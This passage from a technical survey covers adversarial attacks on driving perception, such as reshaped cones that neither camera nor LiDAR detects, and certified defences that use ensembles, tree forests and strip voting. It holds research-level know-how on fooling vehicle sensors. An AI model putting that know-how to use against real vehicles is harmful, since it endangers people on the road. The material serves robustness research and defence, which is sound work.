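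The joint patch is less reliable at hiding the car. Each detector reported both a bus and a car for 25% to 31% of cars. Subtracting all of these double detections from the rates shows only that two detectors reported a bus and no car in at least 35% of cases.

Shapira and colleagues also printed a patch and filmed it on two toy cars, where it succeeded in 95.9% of frames. That patch was for YOLOv5s alone, so the test does not show whether the joint patch works when printed.

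To measure joint failure directly, a tester only has to save every detector's boxes for each frame and apply the merging rule to them.

### One object that neither camera nor LiDAR detects

Many self-driving cars combine a camera with a LiDAR scanner. Engineers often assume that an attacker cannot fool both at once, so the system can always fall back on the other sensor. Stickers change an object's colour but barely affect LiDAR, and earlier laser attacks fooled only LiDAR. An object's shape, however, affects both sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) reshaped traffic cones and other objects so that a car would fail to detect them and drive into them.

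Their method starts from a digital model of a normal cone, with a surface made of connected points. At each step, it simulates what the camera and the LiDAR would record, runs both detectors and moves the points to lower the sum of the two confidence scores. The perturbation budget, usually 2 cm, limits how far each point can move along each axis. The method randomly varies the cone's rotation and position so that it fools the detectors from different viewpoints, and adds a smoothness penalty so that it can be printed.

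LiDAR detectors often include a step that, like a hard vote, has no useful gradient. They divide space into cells and calculate features such as the number of points in each. A point is either inside a cell or not, so moving it slightly usually doesn't change the count. To get a usable gradient, Cao and colleagues replaced this sharp boundary with a steep but smooth curve during the attack. A search that did not use gradients succeeded only 9% of the time, even with twice as many trial objects.

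The attack targeted four combinations of camera and LiDAR detectors from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. It counted as a success only if both detectors missed the object in the same frame. No merging rule could then recover the object, not even the affirmative rule, which is the strongest against hiding. Across 100 recorded road scenes, the altered cone and a bench succeeded every time, and a child-size toy car succeeded in 91% to 97% of scenes. Reducing the limit on changes to the cone's surface from 2 cm to 1 cm lowered the success rate to 93%, and reducing it to 0.5 cm lowered the rate to 76%. Random dents of about the same average size as the 2 cm attack worked only 8% of the time.

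Cao and colleagues then ran three tests beyond the recorded scenes:

| Test | Normal object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size cube, LiDAR on a real car | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Miniature cone, real camera and LiDAR | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed by both at 18 of 20 positions |
| Cone in a driving simulator | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

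The simulator result is especially informative because both detectors missed the cone in every frame as the car approached. No test combined a full-size object with both sensors on a real car. The team lost access to its test car after the LiDAR experiment and ruled out a full attack on a moving vehicle because of cost and safety.

The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of both detectors, which a real attacker might get from open-source code or by taking apart a purchased car. Less knowledge might often be enough, since toy cars designed to fool one combination of detectors also fooled another combination about 75% of the time. Generating an object took about 1,000 optimisation steps and required recordings of the target road, but no queries to a live car.

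Cao and colleagues did not compare this object with one made to fool only the camera or only the LiDAR, so the results don't show how much more an object must be deformed to fool both. They tested only systems that merge the two detectors' outputs by fixed rules, not neural networks that combine the sensor data earlier. Smoothing the inputs was the best defence they tried, and it reduced the cone's success rate to 66% without affecting the detection of normal cones. They did not adapt the attack to this defence, and they left out certified defences because those covered only small changes to digital images.

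### Attacks on fused sensors since 2021

Cao and colleagues suggested, among other things, adding radar. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, describes objects that disturb camera, LiDAR and radar at once and get past the system's redundancy checks. Adding a third kind of sensor therefore does not rule out a joint attack, though it may still make one harder.

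An attacker does not always have to alter every sensor's data. In the "frustum attack" by Hallyburton and colleagues, the attacker changes only the LiDAR data but keeps it consistent with what the camera detects. Many systems match detections by checking whether a LiDAR box, projected into the camera image, overlaps a camera box, and consistent false data can pass this check.

Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that combines an infrared laser with false LiDAR signals to create a fake object instead of hiding a real one. Cao and colleagues had avoided using a separate attack for each sensor because the attacker would have to synchronise them precisely. Khan and colleagues tested their attack only digitally, so it is not clear how difficult synchronisation would be on a road.

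Attacks on fused sensors remain a small part of the field, accounting for only seven of the 48 studies, two of which involve GPS. Researchers propose fusion-based defences in 16 of the studies but, according to Khan and colleagues, often without evidence that these would withstand a coordinated attack.

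## When voting provably raises the attacker's cost

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit, because a stronger attack could lower it. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the system's answer to a given image, so it holds even against attacks not yet invented. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system classifies correctly and with such a proof. For some voted systems the proof relies on the vote itself, and for others it relies almost entirely on the individual members.

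### A majority of robust members

Suppose AlexNet and VGG16 are both proven to classify a particular sign as 20 under any attack within the budget. They then outvote EfficientNet-B0 on every such altered version of the sign, so the majority vote is also 20. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) proves that, for any odd number of classifiers, if more than half keep the same answer under every attack within the budget, the majority vote keeps that answer too.

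If the three networks are provably safe up to distances of 3, 2 and 1, the vote is safe up to 2, because two of the networks are still safe at that distance. In general, the vote's certified distance is the median of its members' distances. On a single image, this argument can never certify the vote to a greater distance than its best member.

The networks' diversity doesn't affect the certified radius. In the flat geometry described earlier, three identical networks with margin d all fail at a distance of d, while a majority of three networks with perpendicular normals fails only at 1.41d. The theorem certifies d in both cases. Beyond d, an attacker can fool each network separately, and the theorem doesn't account for whether one input can fool two of them.

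Voting can still raise certified accuracy over a whole test set. If each of three networks is provably right on 60% of images, independently of the others, at least two of them are provably right on 64.8%. Independence is more plausible here than for errors under attack, because the attacker can't influence which images have proofs. But images that are hard for one network tend to be hard for the others, and even with independence, voting lowers certified accuracy if each network is provably right on less than 50% of images.

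### Proving that two networks cannot fail together

Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, use a verifier to check pairs of networks for shared errors. A verifier is a program that either finds an input that meets given conditions on a network's input and output, or proves that none exists. They join two networks into one with a shared input and check whether any image within an L∞ budget of the original makes both networks wrong. The wrong answers need not match. In one example, one network classifies an altered 9 as a 2 and the other classifies the same image as a 7.

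This query does take diversity into account. If the verifier proves that no two members of a three-member ensemble can both be wrong on the same image within the budget, a hard vote is always right on those images. For perpendicular normals, such proofs would hold up to 1.41d instead of d. They would not cover a soft vote, where one badly fooled network can be enough to make the ensemble wrong.

Amir and colleagues use the answers to choose members:

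1. Train ten networks and find 200 images that all ten classify correctly.
2. Pick five networks and run the query for every pair and every image.
3. Give each network a uniqueness score, which is 1 minus the average share of images on which it can fail together with another member.
4. Replace a low-scoring member with the spare network that scores highest in its place, and repeat as long as the score improves.

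On handwritten digits, two members of the first ensemble had uniqueness scores of about 88% at a budget of 0.02. Replacing either of them with the best spare network clearly increased the number of randomly chosen test images on which the ensemble was provably robust. Replacing a good member of another ensemble with a bad one reduced that number. Ordinary accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. At a budget of 0.06, however, all the ensembles had almost no robustness left.

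The score also mixes robustness with diversity. A network that is hard to fool by itself will share few errors with any other network, so part of the improvement may come from adding a more robust member rather than a more different one.

The verifier also finds many errors that an attack can miss. Amir and colleagues built three gradient attacks to fool two networks at once. On digits, the best of them found 5,574 shared errors, while the verifier found 16,826. These attacks extended FGSM and its iterative version, and a longer PGD attack with several starting points would probably have found more.

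Network size is the main obstacle. Each network had a single hidden layer of 30 units and about 24,000 parameters, whereas AlexNet has tens of millions. Most pair queries took a few seconds, and about 1% timed out. When Amir and colleagues put all five digit-recognition networks into one query, 35% of the queries had no answer after 24 hours.

### Other verified ensembles

Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025), in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, verify ensembles of five small digit classifiers. They explain that soft votes are easier to verify than hard votes because adding up the scores is just one more layer, so the ensemble becomes a single network. With a hard vote, the verifier must consider a large number of possible vote distributions. Verification still ran short of memory on their more complex models.

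They ask whether the answer survives the failure of one member, not an altered image. Replacing one member with a network that had never seen three of the ten digits lowered accuracy by at most 0.16 points. That test averaged the members' probabilities, but the proofs cover summed logits because the verifier can't handle the step that turns logits into probabilities.

*CEAR* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to an ensemble. The system classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and estimates the share that receive the most common answer. If a cautious estimate of that share exceeds one half, no perturbation within a certain radius can change the answer. The radius grows with the noise level and the estimated share. Because the estimate comes from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability. The proof is the same as for a single network, so redundancy helps only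 by making the answers to noisy images more consistent.

Some combination rules lose the members' guarantees. A cascade tries its members in a fixed order and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) proves that the result can be unsound. For example, AlexNet may have no certificate for the original sign, so the cascade returns VGG16's certified "20". On a slightly altered sign, AlexNet may have a certificate for "70", so the system's answer changes even though VGG16's certificate is correct. A majority vote avoids this problem because every member votes on every image.

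### Exact answers for tree ensembles

A decision tree runs a series of tests on single features, such as whether one pixel is brighter than a threshold, and ends at a leaf that contains its prediction. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees. Trees are rare in perception, but they are simple enough that researchers can often calculate the smallest successful attack exactly.

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that vote by comparing one number with thresholds of 10, 12 and 17. The true value is 11, and the attacker can change it by up to 2. The attacker can fool the first tree by lowering the value to 10 or less, or the second by raising it above 12, but can't do both at once and can't reach 17. The vote is therefore safe, although only the third tree is safe by itself and the robust-majority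 theorem can't certify the vote.

An exact check is hard because it must track all such conflicts. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) prove in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that deciding whether any input gives an ensemble a positive total is NP-complete. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which an assignment of true and false must satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause becomes one tree. With 13 clauses, for example, a tree contributes 1 if its clause is true and −13 if it is false, so the total is positive only if every clause is true.

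This hardness doesn't protect ordinary forests. Kantchelian and colleagues turn the attack into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has a yes-or-no variable for every threshold test and another for every leaf. Its constraints require the answers to be consistent (a value below 3 is also below 5), exactly one leaf per tree to be active and match those answers, and the active leaves to add up to the wrong class. The solver minimises the change to the input. When it finishes, it has found a working attack and proved that no smaller one exists.

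They tested two models on telling the digit 2 from the digit 6. One was a random forest of 80 trees, and the other was a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Both had error rates of 0.25% or less, as low as a neural network's, but they were the easiest models to fool under all four norms tested, even easier than linear classifiers. Having 80 or 1,000 members evidently provides little protection by itself.

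Kantchelian and colleagues also trained boosted trees on images with up to 28 altered pixels. The L0 attacks they found on this model were larger than those on any other. But the solver had not finished after a day, and they reported the best attack it found within an hour, so the gain is not proved. It is more certain that the training weakened the model under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, because they found successful changes clearly smaller than the smallest ones possible against the original trees.

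Calzavara and colleagues make the exact check fast by restricting the trees. In a "large-spread" ensemble, thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the budget apart. With a budget of 2, thresholds at 12 and 17 are allowed, but thresholds at 10 and 12 are not. Attacks on different trees then involve different features and can't interfere with each other. The checker finds the smallest attack on each tree, sorts these attacks by size and combines just enough of the smallest to win the vote.

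The size of the combined attack depends on the norm, as it did for members that read separate pixels. Suppose 101 trees are all equally hard to fool. Fooling the 51 that make a majority takes about 7.1 times as large a change as fooling one tree under the L2 norm, but no larger a change under the L∞ norm. The exact L∞ answer matches the one from the robust-majority theorem.

The table shows results for ensembles of 101 trees under the L∞ norm. A range means the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time on some images.

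| Task and budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Proved robust, ordinary | Proved robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| T-shirts and dresses, 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Malware, 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam, 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The restriction doesn't lower accuracy on digits, but lowers it by about 10 points on malware. The higher robustness must come from having fewer trees that an attacker can fool on a given image, since the large-spread condition rules out the other explanation, that attacks conflict with each other. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that for malware and spam the restricted trees rely more on features whose values lie far apart, so small changes rarely cross a threshold.

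Checking the whole digit test set took 129 seconds, whereas the general verifier took about four hours on an ordinary forest and still left 190 images undecided. However, the designer must fix the budget before training, and all four tasks have only two classes. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the method from majority votes to boosted trees but leaves neural networks to future work.

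### Limiting how many votes one change can reach

Software engineers can design variants of a program so that certain attacks can't work on all of them. In an N-variant system, a monitor gives every variant the same input and stops the system if they behave differently. For example, two variants may occupy memory addresses that don't overlap. An attack that depends on a fixed address can then work on at most one of them, and the other crashes, which alerts the monitor. The variants are certain to respond differently to this class of attack, whereas designers using N-version programming can only hope for such a difference. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that need no fixed address, and an attacker can still force a shutdown.

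Something similar is possible for classifiers if each member reads a different part of the input. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, call their version feature partition aggregation. They divide the pixels among the members, so changing one pixel can affect only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. The number of pixels that an attacker can change without effect is therefore at least

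r = ⌊(votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and the lead counts as one vote smaller if a tie would go to the runner-up. A lead of 26 votes protects against any change to 13 pixels, however large.

The sign reader would gain almost nothing from this with only three members. Even if all three networks agreed, the guarantee would cover only one pixel. Hammoudeh and Lowd use 115 members for CIFAR-10, and each sees about 9 of the 1,024 pixels, spread evenly over the image. They also add a run-off in which every member chooses between the two leading classes, including members that first voted for another class. The run-off raised the median guarantee from 11 pixels to 13.

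That guarantee comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the partitioned ensemble classified 62.4% of them correctly with a median guarantee of 13 pixels, and 75.0% with a median of 10. The ordinary three-member ensemble in the DVERGE experiments reached 93.9%. Randomized ablation, an earlier method that classifies up to 100,000 copies of an image with most pixels hidden, reached 64.7% with a median of 10 pixels. It took 5.4 seconds per certificate, compared with 7 milliseconds for the partitioned ensemble.

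The partition also covers attacks on the training data, since each member is trained only on its own pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest applying it to a network of sensors, where an attacker may control one sensor all the time. Three cameras with one network each would be one example. If all three networks read a sign as 20, an attacker who controls one camera can't change the majority. But the guarantee doesn't cover an altered sign, which all three cameras record, or faint noise over a whole image.

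### Votes over strips of an image

An attacker with a sticker changes many pixels, but they are all next to each other. Levine and Feizi (2020) use this fact in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, where a single network casts all the votes. For each vote, the network classifies one narrow vertical strip with the rest of the image hidden, and the class with the most votes wins. Strips that run off one edge continue at the other, so there are as many strips as columns.

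A patch m pixels wide overlaps m + s − 1 strips of width s, so a 5-pixel patch overlaps 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips of width 4 and can change 8 votes. Each vote that moves from the right class to a wrong one reduces the lead by up to 2. The attacker can therefore reduce the lead by at most 16, and any lead of more than 16 is safe.

On a sign image 48 pixels wide, suppose that 33 strips vote for "20" and 15 vote for "70". After the worst attack, "20" still wins by 25 to 23. If the vote had been 32 to 16, the attack could have produced a tie. If a 60 cm sign fills the image, a 5-pixel patch is about 6 cm wide.

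The same calculation holds if the network abstains on a strip or votes for several classes. With 4-pixel strips on CIFAR-10, the system classified 83.8% of unaltered images correctly and certified 57.6% against a 5-by-5-pixel patch. On ImageNet, with a 42-by-42-pixel patch, the figures were 44.6% and 13.9%.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for several defences. They tried the square patch and every rectangle of 24 pixels, from a single row to a single column.

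| Defence | 5-by-5 patch | 24 pixels, worst shape | 24 pixels, best shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting | 57.7% | 0% | 72.7% |
| BagCert, another patch defence | 60.0% | 43.1% | 60.2% |
| Feature partition with run-off | 41.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% |

The zero follows from the strip formula, because a horizontal line 24 pixels long touches at least 24 of the 32 strips, and a safe lead would have to be larger than the total number of votes. A vertical line touches only 4 strips if these are 4 pixels wide. The feature partition gives a lower guarantee against square patches, but that guarantee doesn't depend on the shape the attacker chooses. It also covers several separate stickers, as long as they change no more than 24 pixels in total. With strip voting, two 5-pixel stickers can reach 16 votes, compared with 8 for one sticker, so the lead would have to exceed 32.

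These strip-voting figures are from the 2020 method. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) combines the same kind of vote with vision transformers. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that this considerably improved certified accuracy with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and that the leading methods by then either voted over image regions or masked pixels.

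A defence with higher certified accuracy can have a narrower guarantee. PatchGuard has stronger guarantees than Levine and Feizi's defence, but the 2021 study describes it as brittle because its guarantee disappears if the patch is even slightly larger than planned. Strip voting weakens more gradually, since each extra pixel of patch width raises the necessary lead by two votes.

Levine and Feizi also attacked their system with faint noise over the whole image, which falls outside the guarantee because it reaches every strip. The system's accuracy was somewhat lower than an undefended network's under the same attack.
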